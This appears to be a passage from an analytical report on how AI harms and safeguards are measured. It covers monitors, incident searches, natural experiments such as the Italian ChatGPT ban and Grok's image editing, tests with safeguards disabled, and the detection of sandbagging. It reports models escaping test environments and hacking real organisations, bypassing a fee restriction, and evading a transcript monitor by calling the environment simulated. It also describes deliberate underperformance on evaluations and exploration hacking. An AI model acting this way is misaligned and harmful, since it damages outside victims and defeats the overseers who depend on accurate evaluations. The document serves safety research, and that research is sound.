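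The usual way to get the missing number is to run the monitor on cases already known to be harmful. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In one incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor classified the actions as if that were true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

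Removing the reasoning does not help in every case. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or their results. It would have caught the case only because the model identified the harm and wrote about it. A separate classifier, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in one involving Claude Opus 4.7, and 7% in the research model incident. These figures are shares of actions within a session, so they cannot be used directly as values of d, but they show that detection can vary widely between cases that look alike from outside.

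Known cases also tend to make a monitor look better than it is, because they are the ones somebody managed to find. A monitor that catches most of them may still do badly on cases nobody has found. Removing the visible reasoning was a small designed experiment, and monitoring data alone could not have provided the detection rate needed to interpret that data.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

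The incidents came to light through the largest published search of this kind. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, and two days later Anthropic began to check whether anything similar had happened with its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake. The search was passive observation even though the runs were tests, because Anthropic had carried them out to measure hacking skill and nobody had planned to find out whether the models would attack outsiders.

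Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is right only if the search was complete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

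A search can miss an incident because the transcript is not among those searched, as happened in July, or because the reader does not recognise what the transcript contains. The wider search greatly reduces the first risk. The main evidence about the second is that the search re-identified four incidents out of four, which is encouraging but a very small test. A search that recognised only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, and it would miss all four of another four incidents about 8% of the time. The four incidents were also similar, since they all occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside company, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would recognise other kinds of incident.

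The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so they provide little evidence about what it does when it has one. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a real internet connection and a task it could not complete within the rules. By that count, the rate could be thousands of times higher.

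There were no other severe incidents, but the models did misbehave in milder ways. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described such cases on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

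Despite these limits, the search exposed a gap in Anthropic's pre-release tests. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its standard tests. Researchers can use searches of old records to choose which experiments to run next.

### Missing attackers and late news

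Even a perfect monitor covers only the service it is attached to. People who expect to be monitored can go elsewhere, for instance to an open-weight model on their own computers. If nine attackers in ten do so, the company can see at most a tenth of the attacks. Its records then constrain only the product of three unknown numbers: the rate of attacks, the share that pass through the service, and the chance of detection. Flagged sessions may fall because the company has deterred attackers, or because attackers have moved elsewhere or learned to avoid detection.

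All but one of the cases in Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more powerful Fable and Mythos models was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another. Anthropic points out that safeguards greatly reduce what these models can do for an attacker. That is a plausible explanation for the lack of other cases, but the report would look the same if attackers had not tried to misuse these models in other ways, or had succeeded without being detected.

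Attackers also divide their work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI's October 2025 report described an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. Each company may then see only a fragment that looks innocent. The espionage group of 2025 did something similar within one service by splitting its attack into tasks that each seemed legitimate. Companies can share what they know, as WhatsApp did in the Cambodian case, but this helps only after one of them becomes suspicious.

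A developer can take months to discover an incident. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July 2026 dated from April, and the one it found in August was seven months old. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents found in July. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so victims' reports would have been a poor substitute for Anthropic's search. The public learns of incidents later than the developer does. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and published its account in November.

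Live monitoring can shorten the delay in detecting behaviour that a developer already knows to look for. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. To find behaviour nobody has anticipated, investigators still depend on searching past records after something has prompted them to look.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

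A more radical objection concerns disasters that kill everyone. Anyone who examines the historical record must be alive to do so, and will therefore find no such disaster in it, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and concluded that people who rely on the record will tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes prevent anyone from observing them.

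A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that the yearly chance of a fatal AI catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%, that both possibilities seem equally likely at first, and that ten years then pass without one. The chance of surviving ten years is about 35% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to

0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.99) ≈ 26%.

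One possible objection is that, if the selection effect is taken to its limit, any observer must find a clean record under either hypothesis. Both likelihoods would then be 100%, and the estimate would stay at 50%.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, disputes the supposed bias. A well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why someone might dispute it. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. Although he could never have observed his own death, his survival is still evidence about whether they meant to hit him.

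For AI, the sceptics about the shadow seem to have the stronger argument. People alive before the risk began could have calculated their chance of surviving under each hypothesis, and they can still use those figures afterwards. The case is less clear for asteroid impacts long before humans existed, because nobody was there to make the prediction, and philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence.

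Even if survival counts as evidence, it may be weak evidence. If the higher risk in the example were 1% a year instead of 10%, ten years of survival would lower the probability of that higher risk only from 50% to 48%.

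## Restrictions changed for reasons other than research

Companies, courts and governments sometimes change a restriction for commercial, legal or political reasons. Researchers can learn things from these natural experiments that they can't learn by monitoring under an unchanged restriction. The experiments require little from researchers, because somebody else has already made the decision and taken the risk. But nobody chose the date, the place or the measurements with a study in mind. Other things may have changed in the same week, people may have switched to another service, and there may be no record of the outcome from before the change.

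### Estimating the effect of a change

In a hypothetical case, a court rules that an image generator's filter is unlawful in country A. The company removes the filter there on 1 March but keeps it in country B. The table shows monthly reports of abusive images per 100,000 users.

| | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (filter removed on 1 March) | 31 | 34 | 37 | 40 | 70 |
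| Country B (filter kept) | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 42 |

An interrupted time series uses data from country A alone. Reports there had been rising by 3 a month, so the analyst extends that trend to March, which gives 43, and subtracts this from the actual figure of 70. The estimated effect is 27. This assumes that the old trend would have continued if the filter had stayed, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed the number of reports in March.

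Something else evidently did happen, because reports also jumped in country B. Perhaps a new phone app had made such images popular everywhere. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in B from the change in A:

(70 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 30 − 12 = 18.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that reports in A would also have risen by 12 if the filter had stayed. The countries can start at different levels. Reports in both were rising by 3 a month in the earlier months, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened in March. It fails if something else affects only country A. For example, news coverage of the ruling might prompt more victims there to report images, which would make the estimate too high.

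The estimated effect also depends on whether reports in A would have grown by the same number as in B or by the same percentage. Reports in B rose by 40%. If reports in A would also have risen by 40%, they would have reached 56, and the effect is 14 reports, or 25%, instead of 18 reports. An analyst should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access on 28 April. The block had nothing to do with how well Italians were programming, so economists used it to study how losing an AI assistant affects programmers' output. The technology is now old and the economists measured output rather than harm, so the case is mainly of interest as a trial of the method. Conditions were unusually good because GitHub, a website where programmers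 store and share code, timestamps every public change, so output was recorded before, during and after the ban.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal through the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They matched Italian users with similar French and Portuguese ones and fitted a model that, leaving out an adjustment for public holidays, looks like this:

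log(expected activity) = α + γ + β₁ × (Italy, during the ban) + β₂ × (Italy, after the ban).

Here α is the user's usual level and γ covers whatever affected everyone that week. Because the model uses logarithms, effects are proportional, and the effect of the ban is the ratio e^β₁. For code output this ratio was 0.936, a fall of 6.4%.

Bonabi and colleagues also estimated the gap between Italy and the control countries week by week. None of the differences before the ban was statistically significant, which they take as support for parallel trends. But Italian output relative to the control countries was 6 to 7% higher in the two earliest weeks than in the last week before the ban, a difference as large as the effect. A simple average of the weekly figures suggests that leaving out those two weeks would shrink the estimated fall in output to about 5%.

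Their other headline results are weaker. They report that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But that rise appeared only when they compared the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. The 8.4% fall in the use of new programming languages is significant only by a lenient standard.

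In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban with over 36,000 users, comparing Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before it and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on the chance that a user produced anything on a given day. The less experienced half of users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, which Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute to the time that novices lose on ChatGPT's mistakes. In contrast, Bonabi and colleagues found that the output of the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%.

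An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's work, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported instead that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure counted only releases of new program versions, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

The two main studies also disagree about whether Italians could switch to rival chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates for both that fall after the study period. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, did remain available. Bonabi and colleagues tested for switching to Copilot by comparing projects in languages it supported with projects in languages it did not, and found similar falls in output.

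Users could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. To allow for this, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they expected little VPN use, and got similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped within days, which weakens this check. Evasion would normally make the measured effect too small, so it cannot easily explain the fall that Bonabi and colleagues found, but it could help to hide a fall in the shorter study.

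Easter could also have affected the results, because Good Friday fell a week after the ban began. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore stopped their count the day before Good Friday. They also ran placebo tests, in which they pretended the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Good Friday 2022. These false bans had little apparent effect, which suggests that the holiday did not produce their results.

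*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a closer comparison. It compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. The Italians issued relatively few earnings forecasts during the ban. The researchers also used software that detects AI-written text to check that the Italian analysts had cut back on AI, which the GitHub studies could not do.

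Researchers still disagreed about whether novices gained or lost, even though the ban had a clear date, an unrelated motive and excellent records. Studies of harm will usually have worse data.

### Grok's image editing

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images on the social network X, where users could publicly ask it to alter somebody's photograph. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images posted by Grok in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on it. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research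 group, used a broader definition and estimated that about three million images were sexualised.

These counts show that the released service was producing such images on a huge scale, but they do not isolate the new feature's effect, because publicity from Musk's posts also contributed to the fourteenfold rise.

The tightening of restrictions is even harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reports that X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, after widespread condemnation. On 14 January, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with less than 10% on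 13 and 14 January.

That is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The later sample comes from the day of the announcement and the day before, so much of the fall may have come from the paywall, unannounced safeguards from xAI, or a fading craze. The company also acted because of the surge, and figures often fall after a restriction imposed at the peak of a problem, even if the restriction does nothing.

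Better data exist for the following months. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. An AI model flagged suspicious cases, and a person checked each one. Between 2.94% and 3.05% of the conversations contained intimate imagery that somebody had requested and that was probably non-consensual. The lower figure excludes 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture. Another 1,436 conversations had images the researchers could no longer retrieve, possibly because X had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would have been about 5.8%.

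The difference between this 3% and the half of all images in December does not measure the effect of the safeguards, because the two studies used different definitions. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including people who had consented, while Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled. Nobody applied the stricter definition to a sample from before the tightening. The later study does show that the safeguards did not end the abuse, which continued throughout the five weeks.

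Users could also move to Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics found still allowed more explicit images than X did. The new rules did not apply to the app, but using it as a control group would overstate their effect even more than looking at X alone. If 1,000 requests moved from X to the app, requests would fall by 1,000 on X and rise by 1,000 on the app. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a reduction of 2,000, although the total had not changed.

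Similar displacement seems to have occurred among sexual deepfake forums in 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against such images, on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites, closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites for 48 weeks. It compared deepfake activity on each site with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic categories chosen to match deepfake activity as closely as possible before the two events. Afterwards, deepfake activity on all three sites was at or above the level the control predicted. Counting posts on MrDeepfakes alone would have missed this and made the restrictions look completely successful. The study cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the closure, and on one site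 the increase began before either.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's top models

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, but that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

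The almost three-week suspension of Anthropic's powerful Fable model makes a poor natural experiment. There was almost no baseline, since AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the company had released Fable widely only that week. No customers kept access, so there was no control group, although Americans could have served as one if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. Users could also switch easily to Anthropic's other models, all of which stayed available according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the suspended models returned with additional safeguards, so they were not quite the same as before.

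There seems to be no study of the withdrawal's effect on misuse. The available figures are about market share. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, measured this by traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension. The article attributes the loss mainly to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that took 6.7% of traffic within two weeks.

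But GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days into the suspension, and might have taken customers from Anthropic anyway. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from the week of 9 June, when Fable's launch had lifted it, but only 1.5 points from the week before the launch, when it was 19.1%.

### Releasing a model to everyone or in random order

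A general release lifts a restriction for millions of people at once, but it makes a poor experiment. If everyone gets access on the same day, there is no group without access to compare them with. Some countries never got ChatGPT, but they include China, Iran and North Korea, which differ from the rest in too many ways to make a good control group. A researcher interviewed by GitHub (2024) about the effects of ChatGPT's release similarly said that the study was observational because countries had not received access at random.

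Comparing people who use the model with people who do not is also weak evidence of its effects, because people choose whether to use it and the two groups may differ in other ways. Bonabi and colleagues therefore prefer to study a sudden loss of access rather than gradual adoption, because a ban cuts off keen and reluctant users on the same day.

Harm may also take months to occur or be discovered, and by then other models will have come out, making it hard to trace any change to one of them. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model's files, the developer cannot recall them. Researchers therefore cannot use an equivalent of the Italian ban to test whether the harm stops when access does, and nobody can end the experiment if it goes badly.

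A staggered release avoids several of these problems. The developer divides users into groups, for example by country or customer organisation, and draws lots for the order in which they get access. Every group eventually gets the model, and those still waiting serve as controls. Like the unrelated motive in Italy, the lottery keeps the timing of access from depending on other things that affect the outcome, and it does so more reliably.

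With few groups, chance remains a problem. There are 20 ways to draw three countries out of six, so even if the model has no effect, the three with access will have the three highest rates of harm one time in 20. If four countries out of twelve are drawn to get access first, there are 495 ways, and those four would have the four highest rates by chance only one time in 495.

When groups get access at different times, comparing a new group with an earlier one can also give a wrong estimate, because the model's effect on the earlier group may still be growing. Suppose a model adds 10 incidents in a group's first month of access and 20 in its second. If group B gets access a month after group A, incidents rise by 10 in both groups that month, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. Comparing group B with a group still waiting for access gives the correct figure of 10.

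A staggered release works only if the waiting groups can't get access early. That rules out open weights, since one early recipient could pass the files to everyone else. Researchers must also count harm by the attacker's location, because a criminal in a country that has access can attack victims in a country that is still waiting. And the harm has to be discovered before the last group gets access. One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went undiscovered for seven months, so a release staggered over three months would have ended before anyone knew about it.

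## Tests of models with their safeguards switched off

Releasing a model without its safeguards exposes the public to whatever the safeguards were blocking, even if the release order is random. A laboratory can instead switch off the safeguards on its own copy, give that copy a dangerous task in a simulated environment, and compare its behavior with that of a copy whose safeguards are on. The public version does not change.

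The comparison measures the safeguards only if the task, the tools, the effort and the number of attempts are the same for both copies. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Researchers who gave the copy without safeguards ten attempts and the copy with them one would find a gap of 35 percentage points even if the safeguards did nothing.

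Some safeguards are separate programs that a developer can turn off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute disabled the model's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt unasked if nothing intervened. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real system. A tendency to refuse is harder to remove because the model has learned it. Developers usually train a second, "helpful-only" version that complies with dangerous requests. Researchers are then comparing two slightly different models, so they have to check on harmless tasks that the extra training has not changed the model's general ability.

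### Why two restrictions need four conditions

Models often have several restrictions at once, and the effect of lifting one can depend on whether another is still in place. Suppose researchers give a model the same task 100 times in each of four conditions, with these invented success rates:

| | No internet | Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 2% | 4% |
| Safeguard off | 6% | 40% |

A cautious laboratory might start with both restrictions in place and lift each one separately. It would find that switching off the safeguard raises the success rate from 2% to 6%, and that allowing internet access raises it from 2% to 4%. With both restrictions lifted, the rate is 40%, not the 8% the laboratory would predict by adding the two effects. Lifting only one restriction has little effect because the model either still refuses most requests or is willing to help but lacks the information it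 needs from the internet.

Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the part of the result that the separate effects do not explain:

40 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 32 percentage points.

A factorial design, which tests every combination of restrictions, is the only way to measure their interactions without further assumptions. But five restrictions that can each be on or off make 32 combinations, and estimating an interaction between two of them takes roughly four times as many runs as estimating the average effect of either with the same precision. Laboratories therefore have to choose which combinations to test. The combination with every restriction lifted provides the most information about the worst case, but is also the most dangerous to run.

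### The Zero Energy result

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has no planted route for attackers to find, unlike The Last Ones, an earlier and weaker AISI network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete in April 2026.

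*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The models started on a connected computer with no account on the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

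| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

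Twelve successes in twelve runs support a fairly firm conclusion about this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, all twelve runs would succeed less than 5% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs, the equivalent lower limit is 76%. That limit excludes unfinished runs, and if there was one that would have failed, it drops to about 66%. None of these limits applies to other networks, because AISI did all the runs on this one.

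Several features made Zero Energy easier to break into than a well-defended company. It had no security team, its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The set-up error that gave the models a head start was in the router, and it let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. On the other hand, the network was small and had no real users or neglected old systems, through which attackers often get in. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to break into. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

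AISI said that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, a model can earn this rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy directly tests the second ability if its network counts as hardened. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true, because the two organisations used different targets and there is no common standard for "hardened". The model's failures in Irregular's tests are still a reason not to assume that it can break into anything.

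The missing comparison is the same test with the safeguards on. Its result can't be predicted from OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, because it also depends on how many forbidden answers an attack needs and how many times the attacker can ask. An attacker who needed one answer and could ask ten times would have a 59% chance of getting it, if each refusal were independent of the others. An attacker who needed ten answers and could ask for each only once would almost never succeed. Real attacks fall somewhere between these cases, so measuring how often they succeed requires running the test with the safeguards on.

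### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained private copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mainly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that this tests the model as released, which a determined attacker can retrain. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

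OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second is whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. To answer the first, the researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High". To answer the second, they compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

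In biology, the retraining made a large difference. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the experts' baseline score. The retrained copy still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

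The retraining did little to improve hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused a task in the hacking tests, and the retrained one did not try to browse in 74% of cases. The effect of lifting a restriction therefore depended on the subject, which is also an interaction. A laboratory that had tested only hacking might have concluded that refusals made no difference to what the model would do.

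OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. Their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The finding of a small advance is more secure than the conclusion that the model stays below "High". OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so the study probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them, and the real advance is probably even smaller. The conclusion about "High" depends on OpenAI's own attempt being close to the best anyone could make. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were limited and their tools basic, and both weaknesses would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI was also judging its own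 product, although it had outside reviewers.

Wallace and colleagues point out a further weakness of comparing a release with existing models. If five developers in turn release models that are each 3 points better than the last, every release looks minor, but together they add 15 points. Open models have continued to improve since the study. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. A finding that a model is no more dangerous than o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but developers cannot rely on it when they later release stronger models.

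### What a failure can mean

A success proves that a model has the ability under the conditions of the test, unless a flaw in the test lets it succeed without that ability. To prevent this, OpenAI's researchers blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges.

A model may fail a test only because the researchers did not bring out the ability. Doing so is called elicitation, and the methods include better prompts, further training and scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and divide up a task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a set of software tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. AISI also acknowledges there that it may generally underestimate the most that the models it tests can do.

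Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, a model is allowed to use. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept getting further as it raised the limit, up to 100 million tokens, the highest it tested. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, so with a limit of 70 million at least half of its successes would have counted as failures, unless it had adapted by using fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it is much worse at this task than its successors, but not that it could never succeed.

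A model might also be able to do the task and deliberately do it badly. Researchers call this sandbagging. To see how much it matters, take the earlier example of an analyst who gives a 30% chance to a model being capable, and whose test a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. A failure lowered the estimate to about 4%. If a capable model would sandbag half the time and then always fail, it would pass only 45% of the time, and a failure lowers the estimate only to

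0.30 × 0.55 ÷ (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 20%.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but AISI had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. Models may not need an instruction to underperform, though. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of a test could make models underperform without any training to deceive. The researchers designed the cues to do this, so the finding does not show how often models underperform in normal testing.

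### Telling sandbagging from inability

Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly. It might know 40% of the answers, or it might know 70% and imitate a model that knows 40%. If the imitation is good, the transcripts look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help tell which is true. *Propensities Please* (2026) makes the related point that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to a capability that may be unknown.

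That study uses an intervention to supply the missing baseline. The researchers give a model data-analysis questions, sometimes alone and sometimes with a note saying that the questions belong to a test of dangerous capabilities. If the model does worse with the note, its results without the note show that it can do better. The method works for tasks that look harmless on their own. A request to break into a company network looks dangerous with or without a note, so a model could hide that ability in both conditions.

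Another method, which psychologists use on people suspected of faking memory loss, is to check whether someone scores worse than chance. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. Somebody who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to underperform, but they tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not reveal the underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one such model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time. Researchers can detect this habit by shuffling the options, because the model keeps choosing the same letters whichever answers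 they label. But a model that does not know the answers may also favour certain letters, so the habit alone does not prove that it is sandbagging.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three models from other developers made no false confessions.

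The most demanding trial of detection methods so far is a contest run by AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform but had odd habits, such as frequently using double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. The organisers could use the password to prove that the two underperforming models could do better. A second team had to find them without knowing the password.

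In the first phase, the second team spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and classifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Coin tosses would classify 2.5 models correctly on average, and one or none about 19% of the time. With only five models, these results do not prove that the team's methods are worse than guessing, but they give no reason to trust them either.

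Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise in score did not identify a sandbagger. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the relevant one whatever the reason for the earlier score. But anyone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know whether it was sandbagging, and training did not show that reliably.

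Whether training removes sandbagging depends on the kind of training. Taylor and colleagues found that training the models on other tests, or training them not to refuse, did not remove it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to strengthen. Jang and colleagues built models that deliberately underperformed, then tried to recover their abilities with methods that included a version of OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss. One model normally passed about 65% of coding tests, but only about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning left the lower figure almost unchanged. Another model got worse at biology questions in the test setting while it improved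 elsewhere.

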